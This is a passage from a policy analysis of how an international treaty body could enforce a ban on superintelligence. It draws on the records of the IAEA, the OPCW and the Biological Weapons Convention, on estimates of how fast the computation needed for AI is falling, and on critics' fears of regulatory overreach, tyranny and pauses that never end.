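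The weakness of the IAEA model is that its inspections rest mainly on the NPT, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons. The same five states hold vetoes on the Security Council, and the IAEA inspects only the civilian sites they volunteer. The Council also decides on enforcement. The UN Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force.

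The OPCW model suits a ban best, because the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits the same things for every member, including the great powers. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any other. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

If a former employee reported an illegal training run in California, the United States could block an inspection by itself under the MIRI agreement. Under the chemical weapons rules, it would have to persuade 31 other governments to block it within 12 hours. It could still turn the inspectors away, but it would be openly breaking a treaty.

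The OPCW's members have also found a way round a veto. In 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint inquiry into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The following June, members voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW assign blame itself.

Punishing a great power is harder under any of these models. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, and American chemical companies supported ratification in 1997 partly because they feared losing exports. An AI treaty could restrict trade in chips in the same way. But if the United States were the offender, members would have to withhold chips from the country that designs most of them. Their strongest option would be to withhold the Dutch machines that chip factories need, although those machines contain American parts.

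### Obeying rules that states helped to make

Supporters of a broad body expect governments to comply more readily with rules they helped write. An official who has to close a profitable laboratory can tell voters that their country negotiated the limit and that foreign laboratories face the same one. Studies of the general link between legitimacy and compliance have had mixed results, but India's record supports part of the argument.

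India took part in the talks that produced the NPT, then refused to sign because the treaty favoured the five states that already had nuclear weapons. It later built its own. But India joined the Chemical Weapons Convention at the start, declared a stockpile it had kept secret, and finished destroying it in 2009. India had a voice in both negotiations, so a voice alone wasn't enough to win its support, and equal rules probably mattered more.

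The comparison isn't a clean test, because India had a nuclear-armed rival in China and much less use for chemical weapons than for nuclear ones. Governments might see superintelligence as similar to either weapon. If they believe Miotti's claim that it would be a threat to whoever built it, they should find it relatively easy to give up. If they think it would win wars, equal rules may not be enough to keep them from building it.

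A ban on superintelligence has one advantage over the NPT. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so the treaty wouldn't need to divide its members into those allowed to keep it and those forbidden to acquire it.

### Whether many members prevent capture

The other argument for broad membership is that a government or company would find it harder to steer dozens of states than two. That's clearly true of formal votes. Stopping a chemical weapons inspection, for example, takes 31 votes. But states can also influence a body through its budget and its choice of director.

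In 2002, the United States wanted to remove the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, who was trying to bring Iraq into the convention while it was preparing for war there. The United States was the largest contributor to the OPCW's budget and had the support of other major funders. Members dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The OPCW had well over a hundred member states, but that didn't protect him, largely because so many preferred to stay out of the quarrel.

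AI would give the great powers even more to bargain with. Chatham House, a London think tank, says that many developing countries and middle powers care more about access to AI technology than about regulating it. A government that needs American chips or Chinese models could easily be persuaded to abstain.

The treaty could reduce the body's dependence on large contributors. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes states that own chemical weapons pay for verifying that the weapons are destroyed, and an AI treaty could similarly charge the owners of large data centres. Chatham House cites an estimate that the biggest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026. A levy of 0.1% on that would raise $527 million, roughly as much as the IAEA's regular budget. The companies would then be paying their own inspectors, so the treaty would have to make the levy compulsory and give the companies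 no say in how the money is spent.

### Slow negotiations and weak rules

The most obvious objection to a broad body is that it would take too long to negotiate. Diplomats in Geneva began work on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1980, and it took effect in 1997. The IAEA opened in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, but even four years is a long time in AI. Miotti himself thinks the resources needed to build superintelligence might become too small to monitor within a few years. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, complained in September that delay helps only the big technology companies and their backers (New Vision's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026)).

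Changing the rules later can be slow as well. In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent, a type that wasn't on the convention's lists of controlled chemicals. In November 2019, members agreed to add such agents, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Suppose an AI treaty took that long to lower its training threshold, and the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the rate MIRI cites. Developers would then need only about a twelfth as much computation, so the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 8 × 10²² FLOP to be as strict as before.

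The best answer is to let all members make the treaty and elect a council, then let the council or its director change the threshold quickly. The treaty draft on Yudkowsky and Soares's website does something similar. Smaller states would have to accept changes they hadn't voted on, but they could vote the council out.

A broad membership needn't slow inspections, since an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless a large majority objects. MIRI's two-country council would be faster mainly at agreeing on a new ceiling.

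Large bodies also tend to settle for weak rules. Chatham House warns that the UN's habit of seeking consensus limits agreements to what the least willing state will accept. Negotiators can avoid this by voting, but they may then lose the countries that matter most. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is strict and still includes the great powers. It was helped by a smaller deal in 1990, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty likewise grew out of matching American and Soviet drafts. So a broad AI treaty would probably also need Washington and Beijing to agree first, as MIRI proposes. The remaining disagreement with MIRI is whether other states should then get a real share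 of control.

### Whether any existing body could cope with a crisis

Chatham House doubts that any current institution is well suited to handling a global AI crisis. It points out that the UN lacks the speed and technical skill, is cutting its spending, and generally can't override sovereign governments on technology. Supporters of a new body can accept these criticisms, which are part of their reason for wanting one.

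A new body would also face other obstacles that Chatham House describes. The United States sees no reason to bind its own industry, and China can't accept outsiders examining confidential AI models and how companies trained them. The chemical weapons rules protect secrets by letting a host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before inspectors enter. An AI inspection would be useless under those rules, so negotiators would need a way to check computers without exposing their contents.

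Chatham House also expects that serious governance of AI may emerge only after a crisis makes inaction unacceptable. A treaty body can move fast in a crisis if it already exists, so governments would not necessarily have to improvise. In 2013, OPCW inspectors reached Damascus less than six weeks after a sarin attack on its suburbs, once Washington and Moscow had agreed on a plan.

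## The case that nobody can be trusted to run a ban

A treaty body that already exists can act fast in a crisis, but some critics think it shouldn't exist at all. They expect any regulator strong enough to stop superintelligence to outgrow its task, outlast the need for it or do the job badly, whether two governments control it or a hundred. The economist Robin Hanson thinks it would have to supervise more and more of the world's computers. The AI researcher Nora Belrose fears that it would lead to permanent tyranny, and another researcher, Matthew Barnett, fears that a temporary ban would never end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists ways a badly run pause could do harm. These arguments often appear together, but they rest on different premises, and some are much better than others.

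### Why the regulator would have to grow

In September 2026, Hanson argued that a regulator trying to control AI of any given power would have to watch every country, company and organisation that could afford it, and that their number grows each year. He points out that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a plausible range of threefold to thirtyfold. He sees no obvious point at which the regulator's reach would stop growing. Most supporters of strict limits want to regulate a handful of leading companies, and some think a treaty between the United States and China would be enough.

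He also thinks AI would be hard to define in law. Today's best systems share a recognisable structure, but other structures might work too, and a definition broad enough to include those could cover most software. Agencies tend to widen their remit even when technology and public opinion stay the same. An AI regulator would also have a sound technical reason to widen its remit, so it could do this without any bad motives.

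A regulator could avoid some of this by controlling only the most powerful systems of the day and lifting controls on older ones as the frontier advances. But a ban would stop the frontier from advancing, so as costs fell, more people could afford to build a banned system.

Supporters of verification have noticed the same problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors must monitor either a growing amount of computing power or a large amount from the start.

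### A 16-chip limit after three years

The MIRI agreement lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored buildings. If the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, the limit would have to fall at the same rate to keep an unmonitored cluster as harmless as it is now. The limit would be about 5.3 chips after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three.

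If the regulator left the limit at 16 instead, cheating would get much easier. After three years of threefold annual improvement, a hidden cluster of that size could do in 27 days what now takes about two years.

Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit might have to drop to eight chips, which at this rate would happen in less than eight months. They also say that clusters may become quite difficult to find below 100 chips. Very roughly, 0.6 of an H100 is equivalent to two or three of the best gaming cards. A year later the limit would fall to about one card, and inspectors would be looking for hardware that people keep at home.

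### Falling prices and falling computation

With Hanson's tenfold figure, the limit would fall to 0.6 of a chip in about 17 months. But his figure measures price, and the chip limit depends on computation, which doesn't fall at the same rate.

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated how much of the fall in the price of running AI models came from better algorithms. They collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and compared models with similar scores on tests of science, mathematics and programming. The price of a given score fell between fivefold and tenfold a year. They then narrowed the comparison to models that anyone can download and host, because competition keeps the profit margin on those small. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they found a fall of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms in a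 broad sense.

The rest of the price decline doesn't affect the chip limit, because smaller profits and cheaper chips don't reduce the computation behind each answer or the number of chips a cheat needs. But cheaper chips let more people buy enough to cheat, so Hanson is right to use price when he counts the organisations a regulator would have to watch. At 2025 prices, 0.6 of an H100 was worth about $18,500. If hardware prices fall by a factor of 1.3 each year, a common estimate, that capacity would cost about $8,400 after three years.

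The threefold figure is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 3.22 for one of the science tests, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75, and notes that this estimate comes from a few models over a short period. A MIRI post from December 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimates how quickly the computation used to train models that match earlier ones fell. Its best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. Critics replied that newer models may have been trained more heavily for the tests, and that some of them use less computation in training but more each time they answer.

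| Fall per year | What the figure measures | Time for a 16-chip limit to reach 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54-fold | Computation to run a model, low estimate | 7.6 years |
| 3-fold | Computation to train a model, MIRI agreement | 3 years |
| 6.75-fold | Computation to run a model, high estimate | 1.7 years |
| 10-fold | Price of running a model, Hanson | 1.4 years |
| 20-fold | Computation to train a model that catches up with earlier ones, MIRI post | 1.1 years |

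These times assume that 16 hidden chips are only just tolerable today. There may be some slack, because MIRI deliberately set its limits low. Suppose a dangerous model would need 10²⁶ FLOP with current algorithms. Sixteen chips would take 200 years to train it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it would be more than four years before those chips could train it in two years. With this slack, the regulator would start growing later but would still have to grow just as fast.

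A ban might also slow the rate at which small models catch up with large ones. Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is cheaper than rediscovering everything. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If no one may build a larger model, the small ones would eventually catch up with the systems of the year the ban began. Getting beyond those would require new ideas, because there would be no better model to copy.

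That would reassure a regulator only if the existing systems were harmless, because the MIRI agreement lets people keep running them. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues didn't think existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They accept that once models can automate a lot of AI research, a ban would also have to control how people use them, which would require more invasive monitoring. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that models are already automating some of this research, so a ban that began now would probably have to cover more than the 2025 draft does.

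### Whether banning research would stop the growth

Scher and colleagues accept Hanson's main premise. They write that on present trends, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, that monitoring them may be impossible, and that it is "certainly not morally desirable" to try. They propose banning research that makes training more efficient and research on better AI chips. This is the most important reply to Hanson, because if efficiency stopped improving, the chip limit could stay where it was.

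The research ban would have to work extremely well. To keep the chip limit from falling below eight over 20 years, the longer of the two treaty lifetimes Bourgon suggested, it would have to hold efficiency gains to at most 3.5% a year. Efficiency is now improving by 200% a year. Cutting that to 50% would be a remarkable achievement, but the limit would still fall to 0.6 of a chip in about eight years.

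A ban would probably slow AI research a lot. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Most of them want a legal, well-paid job. If no one could fund or publish this research, be hired to do it, or run large experiments, most of it would stop.

A slowdown to 3.5% is harder to believe. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2. An equivalent discovery would immediately lower the safe limit from 16 chips to about two. They also admit that a few people with ordinary hardware could work on a different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

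Better data may be another gap. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of the gains credited to algorithms might come from better training data. The MIRI draft restricts better training methods, which presumably include some ways of selecting data. But a publisher that digitises good textbooks also improves the data, and a regulator would have to decide whether that counts as AI research.

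### What the research ban adds to the regulator's power

Suppose a doctoral student in São Paulo finds a way to train general-purpose models with half the usual computation. Her discovery alone would be a reason to cut the chip limit from 16 to eight. Under the MIRI draft, officials at the Coalition Technical Body could class the work as prohibited. Brazil would then have to stop it, and no one in any member country could fund, supervise, publish or teach it.

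Under the draft, each government must set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries, so the student would be expected to hand hers over. American and Chinese officials could interview her, perhaps with a Brazilian official present, and track where she worked afterwards. They could also place auditors in a laboratory whose work was hard to distinguish from forbidden work. Brazil would have to set penalties strong enough to deter her from continuing. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

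They cite American nuclear law as a precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out alone. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979, the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

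Very few people worked on hydrogen bombs, but about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. They expect monitoring to cover only a small part of this group, and the draft exempts research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. But the draft lets the technical body redefine what counts as restricted research, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes. Chip designers could come under the same controls, including those working on consumer hardware that is also good for training AI.

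The research ban answers Hanson's argument about computers while confirming his prediction about scope. The regulator might never need to search people's homes for graphics cards, but only because it would have a say in what universities teach and what scientists publish.

### Whether this amounts to a world government

Hanson thinks that even a regulator with modest aims would soon need authority over many countries, which would in effect require a world government. Existing global regulators can do little more than criticise and persuade, whereas an AI regulator would have to force countries to comply.

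Critics answer that the world has largely controlled nuclear weapons without a world government. Most countries have never built them, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, though it governs no country. This answer works for the early years of a ban, because large data centres, like enrichment plants, are expensive, easy to spot and dependent on a few suppliers, so a treaty could cover them in a similar way.

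The IAEA becomes a less useful precedent over time. The materials for a nuclear bomb have stayed scarce for 80 years, while the computation needed for a given AI model gets cheaper every year. If the limit on computing power fell to a single graphics card, inspectors would have to cover at least tens of millions of homes, and the IAEA would no longer be a useful precedent.

Even that wouldn't strictly require a world government. Nearly every country has signed the UN drug conventions, which oblige governments to police what people keep at home, and each government does this with its own officers. But such a system can miss many violations, as drug enforcement shows. MIRI believes that one undetected project could kill everyone, so it couldn't accept a comparable failure rate. Hanson's claim therefore holds only if the research ban fails to stop efficiency from improving and the regulator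 tolerates no violations.

### Whether the machinery would lead to tyranny

Belrose argued in 2023 that governments probably couldn't agree on a global pause, and that a pause would do more harm than good if they did. She thought the system needed to enforce it would raise the risk of a permanent global tyranny, which she counted as an existential catastrophe. She didn't develop this argument, but referred readers to an essay Barnett published in the same debate.

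Barnett compares an AI pause to the effort to end tax havens. Governments have tried for years to get rid of them, but they persist because each haven profits from undercutting everyone else. A country that broke an AI pause could gain far more than a tax haven does, so Barnett argues that a lasting pause would need an authority able to overrule any country that wanted to leave.

Enforcement would become harder at the same time. Barnett put the price of 10²⁴ FLOP at around $1 million in 2023, and noted that the human brain runs on 12 watts, so human-level intelligence doesn't inherently need a data centre. Making computer hardware about ten times more expensive might add only a decade of delay. Much algorithmic progress comes from small experiments and published papers, so stopping it would mean policing what most people regard as free speech. Barnett concluded, with some uncertainty, that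 sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

A critic replied that people and governments would abandon the pause before they accepted a police state. This seems right for democracies. If inspectors came to people's homes looking for graphics cards, voters would probably elect someone who promised to stop it, and the ban would collapse rather than become a tyranny. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. But those governments can already search homes and censor scientists without an AI treaty, though a treaty would give them another excuse to do so and perhaps some help from abroad.

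The argument is weakest where it moves from a harsh regime to a permanent one. Harsh regimes have usually fallen eventually, often under pressure from freer or richer rivals. A global regime would have no such rivals, which is the best reason to think it might last. But the MIRI agreement would leave the world's armies and most of its laws under national control, and either of its two leading governments could wreck it by withdrawing. A Chinese government that disliked how Washington used the inspectors could easily resist. Belrose's fear applies much more to a single world authority with its own police.

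Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse centralised computing, monitored training and the tracking of researchers, but they think the race to superintelligence is more likely than these controls to produce authoritarian rule. They propose to limit abuse through multilateral control, narrow powers and transparency. The draft includes some of these safeguards, such as a rule that inspectors may not carry data away. But a power to redefine restricted research isn't narrow, and the draft provides no independent court where the student in São Paulo could challenge its use.

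### Whether a pause would harden

Barnett's other argument does not depend on a police state. He put the probability at 10% to 50% that governments would delay advanced AI, with no fixed end date, by at least a decade compared with an unregulated market. Legislators could order this openly or repeatedly extend a short pause, as has happened with other technologies. They could also set safety rules so strict that nobody could meet them.

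Barnett expected that a pause would be extended by default because of the likely test for ending it. If companies had to prove that a new system was safe, they would have to show that it wasn't hiding its intentions, and no one knows how to do that. He doubted that they could meet this standard within decades.

A pause would also become riskier to end the longer it lasted. Belrose calculated that if the price of computing kept halving every two and a half years, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Developers could use all of that extra computing as soon as a ban ended. Officials would foresee this jump and might extend the ban to avoid it, which would make the next jump bigger. MIRI's ban on research into better chips would weaken this cycle, because chips would improve less during the pause.

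Supporters of a ban can reply that they have never hidden how long it might last, and that it should last as long as the danger does. MIRI wants to be ready for a halt lasting decades, and one critic of Bostrom wrote that any realistic pause would continue until there was a worldwide consensus on lifting it. Barnett's argument is strongest against politicians who promise voters a six-month pause without a test for when to end it.

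In *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, an opinion piece for an outlet that campaigned against Covid restrictions, Roger Bate similarly argues that authorities seldom admitted mistakes during the pandemic and that institutions rarely give up extraordinary powers willingly. The first claim has some force, but the second fits the pandemic badly, because nearly all governments ended their lockdowns and travel bans, mostly within about three years.

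### Badly run pauses

Bostrom's list is broader than the other arguments and more tentative. He says it isn't a policy recommendation, and he isn't against pausing as such. In many of his models, the best course is to develop advanced AI quickly and then wait some months or a few years before deploying it fully. But he warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

Several items on the list describe incompetence. Badly written rules could produce what he calls safety theatre, in which companies fill in forms and useful products arrive late, but the real risk stays the same. Belrose predicted in 2023 that safety researchers would need official permission for experiments that might also make AI more capable, and that companies would exploit loopholes, for instance by building models with fewer parameters than the legal limit but using them more efficiently.

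Governments might exempt themselves from a pause or cheat on it. If a pause had an exception for national security, AI work would move from companies to armed forces. Bostrom expects this to bring more destructive uses, less public oversight, a greater risk of coups, and perhaps less competent safety work. Countries might also run secret projects or accuse each other of doing so, and the accusations alone could start a conflict.

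The MIRI draft shows how a military exception could arise. It does not exempt military and intelligence data centres outright, but it gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and relies more on automated checks there. A government that wanted to cheat would do it at one of those sites. Scher and colleagues explain that armed forces may not want any monitoring, and that different rules for different sites would make the agreement easier to accept. They also say that other members might see this as unfair.

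Bostrom also lists harms that a long pause could cause. A strong control apparatus could push the world towards totalitarianism, or a brief moratorium could turn into what he calls a "permaban". In an extreme case, the pause might hold until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware. No one could govern it then, so Hanson's problem would return at the end of the ban.

One critic of the list called it mostly strawmen. A pause in 2023 might have come too early, but the critic thought that unlikely for a pause in 2026. This answers one item on the list, and the growth in AI's abilities since 2023 supports it. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, the critic pointed out that weapons controls haven't made the world totalitarian, and added that large data centres are no harder to control than weapons at present. That is a fair reply for now, but it may not hold if costs keep falling.

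The critic replied that most of the institutional items only describe a pause that fails. If work goes underground or countries cheat, the critic argued, there hasn't been a real pause, and racing ahead might still be worse. But a failed pause could leave the world worse off than before. For example, once the most advanced research has moved into military laboratories, repealing the pause may not bring it back into the open.

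Supporters of MIRI's plan could write the agreement to avoid many of these failures, for instance by applying the same inspections to military sites, but governments might not accept such terms. The short pause that Bostrom's models support also needs a capable institution, which would have to recognise the right moment, halt deployment within weeks and lift the halt once the safety work was done.

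## Whether an international body could do the job competently

Even the short pause that Bostrom's models support needs people who can tell whether a laboratory has stopped. International inspectors have done similar work on nuclear and chemical weapons for decades. They have usually been good at checking governments' declarations but poor at finding what they hid, and an AI ban would require inspectors to do both.

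### How well treaties work in general

The broadest evidence comes from a study that Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Poirier and Hoffman summarise it for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The team gathered 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties between three or more countries, converted the results to a common statistical scale, and pooled those from the 82 better studies. The treaties covered the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only the trade and finance treaties measurably produced their intended effects.

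An AI ban would be a security treaty, so this is discouraging. But the team also looked at how treaties outside trade and finance were designed, and only enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by more countries also tended to have weaker effects, though Poirier and Hoffman call that pattern only suggestive. It gives some support to MIRI's plan to start with two countries.

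These results are a weak guide to inspections. Under many human rights treaties, oversight means a committee reads governments' reports on themselves, which has little in common with taking samples at a chemical plant. The finding about enforcement is more useful, because under most plans for an AI ban, members would impose a trade penalty by refusing to sell chips to countries outside it. But members of an AI ban would be giving something up, unlike members of a trade treaty, who gain from it every day.

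### Why some organisations do better than others

Some international bodies perform much better than others that look similar on paper. Ranjit Lall's *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017) compared 53 of them, using official ratings by five governments and a survey of the bodies' own staff. The World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization both work on food security. Nearly every country belongs to both, and each had about 4,000 full-time staff and a similar governing board. Yet the World Food Programme ranked eighth of 50 organisations, while the Food and Agriculture Organization ranked fifth from the bottom.

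Lall thinks international bodies perform poorly more because of their member governments than because officials pursue their own goals, which is the usual explanation. Governments set up a body for a shared purpose, and each is then tempted to use it for national ends. Bodies with real freedom from their members therefore perform better, but a charter can't guarantee that freedom. It comes partly from formal alliances with other groups, such as charities, and partly from work so technical that governments find it hard to second-guess. In a University of Oxford notice about his later book, Lall says institutions can be effective only if powerful members don't capture them.

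The evidence has limits. The ratings came from governments that give aid, and most of the bodies they rated deliver aid. Staff at a successful body may also report more freedom because governments interfere less with bodies that do well. Still, the theory fits the history of weapons inspection well, and it counts against the MIRI agreement, which would let either of two governments veto any decision by the technical body.

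AI inspection would be technical, but that protects inspectors only if they understand the work better than the governments that supervise them, and in AI the companies understand it best.

### Nuclear inspectors in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout the 1980s. IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and checked the reactor fuel there against Iraq's records. In November 1990 they found all of it in place. Meanwhile thousands of Iraqis were working on a bomb, some of them in other buildings on the same site.

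The inspectors missed this because they went only where Iraq had declared nuclear material. The IAEA could legally ask for special inspections elsewhere, but it had never done so to look for a secret site. Iraq was also enriching uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the 1940s, and few foreign experts expected anyone to revive it.

National intelligence services did little better. When the American-led air campaign against Iraq began in January 1991, its planners had listed two nuclear targets, but inspectors later found more than 20 sites. This matters because the MIRI agreement relies on American and Chinese intelligence to find what inspectors can't.

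After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council let inspectors go anywhere in the country. In June 1991, a team photographed lorries carrying the electromagnets away from a military base while guards fired warning shots. Over the next few years, inspectors dismantled the programme. In March 2003, the IAEA's director told the Security Council that his staff had found no evidence that Iraq had revived it. The American and British governments didn't believe him and invaded, but he was right. The agency had missed a large bomb programme in 1990, but 13 years later it did better than two of the world's best-funded intelligence services, mainly because it had far stronger powers.

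No ordinary member would accept such powers, but the IAEA did get some of them. It began to use satellite images and intelligence from members, and its inspectors started wiping surfaces for particles that show how highly uranium has been enriched. In 1997, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which a state declares more of its research and manufacturing and admits inspectors to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. More than 140 states have brought it into force. The agency has roughly 300 inspectors and spends somewhat over €150 million a year on inspection work.

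### The loss of access in Iran

Iran applied the Additional Protocol for a few years but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021. Inspectors could still visit its declared enrichment plants, and they had a good idea of what was in them. In early 2023, their samples contained particles of uranium enriched to 83.7%, close to weapons grade. By mid-June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

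On 12 June 2025, Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) planned to visit the next day, but Israel started bombing Iran that day. The United States later joined, and the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. In November 2026, the agency still didn't know exactly where the new plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

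The agency also doesn't know what happened to the enriched uranium. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported that Iran had kept inspectors out of the bombed sites for about a year and a half. The inspectors' only visits in the latest quarter were to the undamaged Bushehr power station. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear sites again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran says talks on monitoring can't proceed while it faces military threats, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that inspectors are ready and nothing technical is stopping them.

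The inspectors lost track of the uranium because of a war and a refusal of access, so it would be unfair to call this incompetence. But a ban that depends on inspection fails if inspectors lose track of what they are monitoring, whatever the reason.

The Iranian case also counts against the military strikes that Article XII of the MIRI agreement allows. Bombing badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but it ended most of the monitoring and left the most dangerous material unaccounted for. Chips would be easy to move before or after a strike, because a thousand H100s come in about 125 servers, which would fit in one or two lorries.

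### Destroying declared chemical weapons

The OPCW has the most impressive record of any disarmament body. Eight countries declared stockpiles of chemical weapons. India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the NACWC, puts the total at 70,493 tonnes of the most dangerous category and 1,811 tonnes of a less lethal one. OPCW staff carried out 2,053 inspections at 46 destruction sites. Chemistry World reported that the United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile, in Kentucky, on 7 July 2023.

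The work ran past the convention's original 2007 deadline, and IDSA (2021), an Indian defence think tank, called the job far bigger than the negotiators had imagined. But the inspectors' part was fairly simple. The owners had said where the weapons were and had agreed to get rid of them, and a destroyed shell needs no further inspection. AI chips would stay in use under a ban, so somebody would have to monitor them for as long as the ban lasted.

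The OPCW has about 500 staff. Its members approved a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). The same decision called on 32 members to pay overdue contributions. The biggest cloud companies were together expected to invest more than the OPCW's yearly budget every two hours in 2026.

The budget already limits what inspectors can do. They also check the civilian chemical industry, where nearly 5,000 plants are open to inspection, but the OPCW planned only 210 of these inspections in 2026. At that rate, visiting every plant once would take more than 20 years, though inspectors go to the riskier ones more often. In a statement to the other members, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India pressed for a return to the 241 inspections a year that were normal before Covid-19.

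### What Syria hid

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International teams removed or destroyed them within a few years, during a civil war. But Syria had kept some weapons back, and in 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun.

OPCW experts found gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration from 2014 onwards and never confirmed that it was complete. They couldn't settle the matter because President Bashar al-Assad's government controlled where they went and whom they met. At one point it refused a visa to their leading technical expert. OPCW member states suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a penalty they had never used before, but Assad still didn't open the sites.

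Members of the convention could have demanded a challenge inspection, but none is known to have done so since the convention took effect. Some governments doubtless feared that inspectors would find nothing and that the accused would then look innocent. Challenge inspections are the convention's strongest tool on paper, so members' apparent reluctance to use them is a poor sign for any AI treaty that copies them.

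The inspectors made real progress only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW now suspects at least 100 more (Naharnet, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). In May 2026, inspectors and Syrian officials found rockets of the type used to kill about 1,400 people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta in 2013 (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). The find included 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions (Hürriyet Daily News, *Syria finds remnants of Assad’s chemical weapons*). The OPCW confirmed that the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 bombs by September (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026).

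The OPCW's work in Syria was difficult even with a friendly government. The *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes a search for 75 undeclared gas cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Former weapons experts had told OPCW staff about the cylinders in August 2025, but the base wasn't safe to visit until January, and by then they had gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that they had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard. Evidence at an AI laboratory could disappear faster, because the laboratory could delete its training logs in minutes.

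Arias also told the council that 19 of the 26 questions about Syria's declaration remained unresolved. He had no authority to investigate reports of chemical weapons in Sudan unless a government asked, and none had made a request he considered sufficiently substantiated.

Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he didn't expect his country's declaration ever to be completely accurate. At the UN Security Council, Russia's delegate dismissed the OPCW as long since compromised, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Russia had been Assad's main ally, so its judgement isn't worth much, but its dismissal of the OPCW shows that disputes about weapons can continue after they are found.

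### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans germ weapons completely but provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its own weapons programme at about the same time. It ran much of the work through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

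In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but no outsider could go and look, and some eminent Western scientists found the official story plausible. The argument went on until the early 1990s, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

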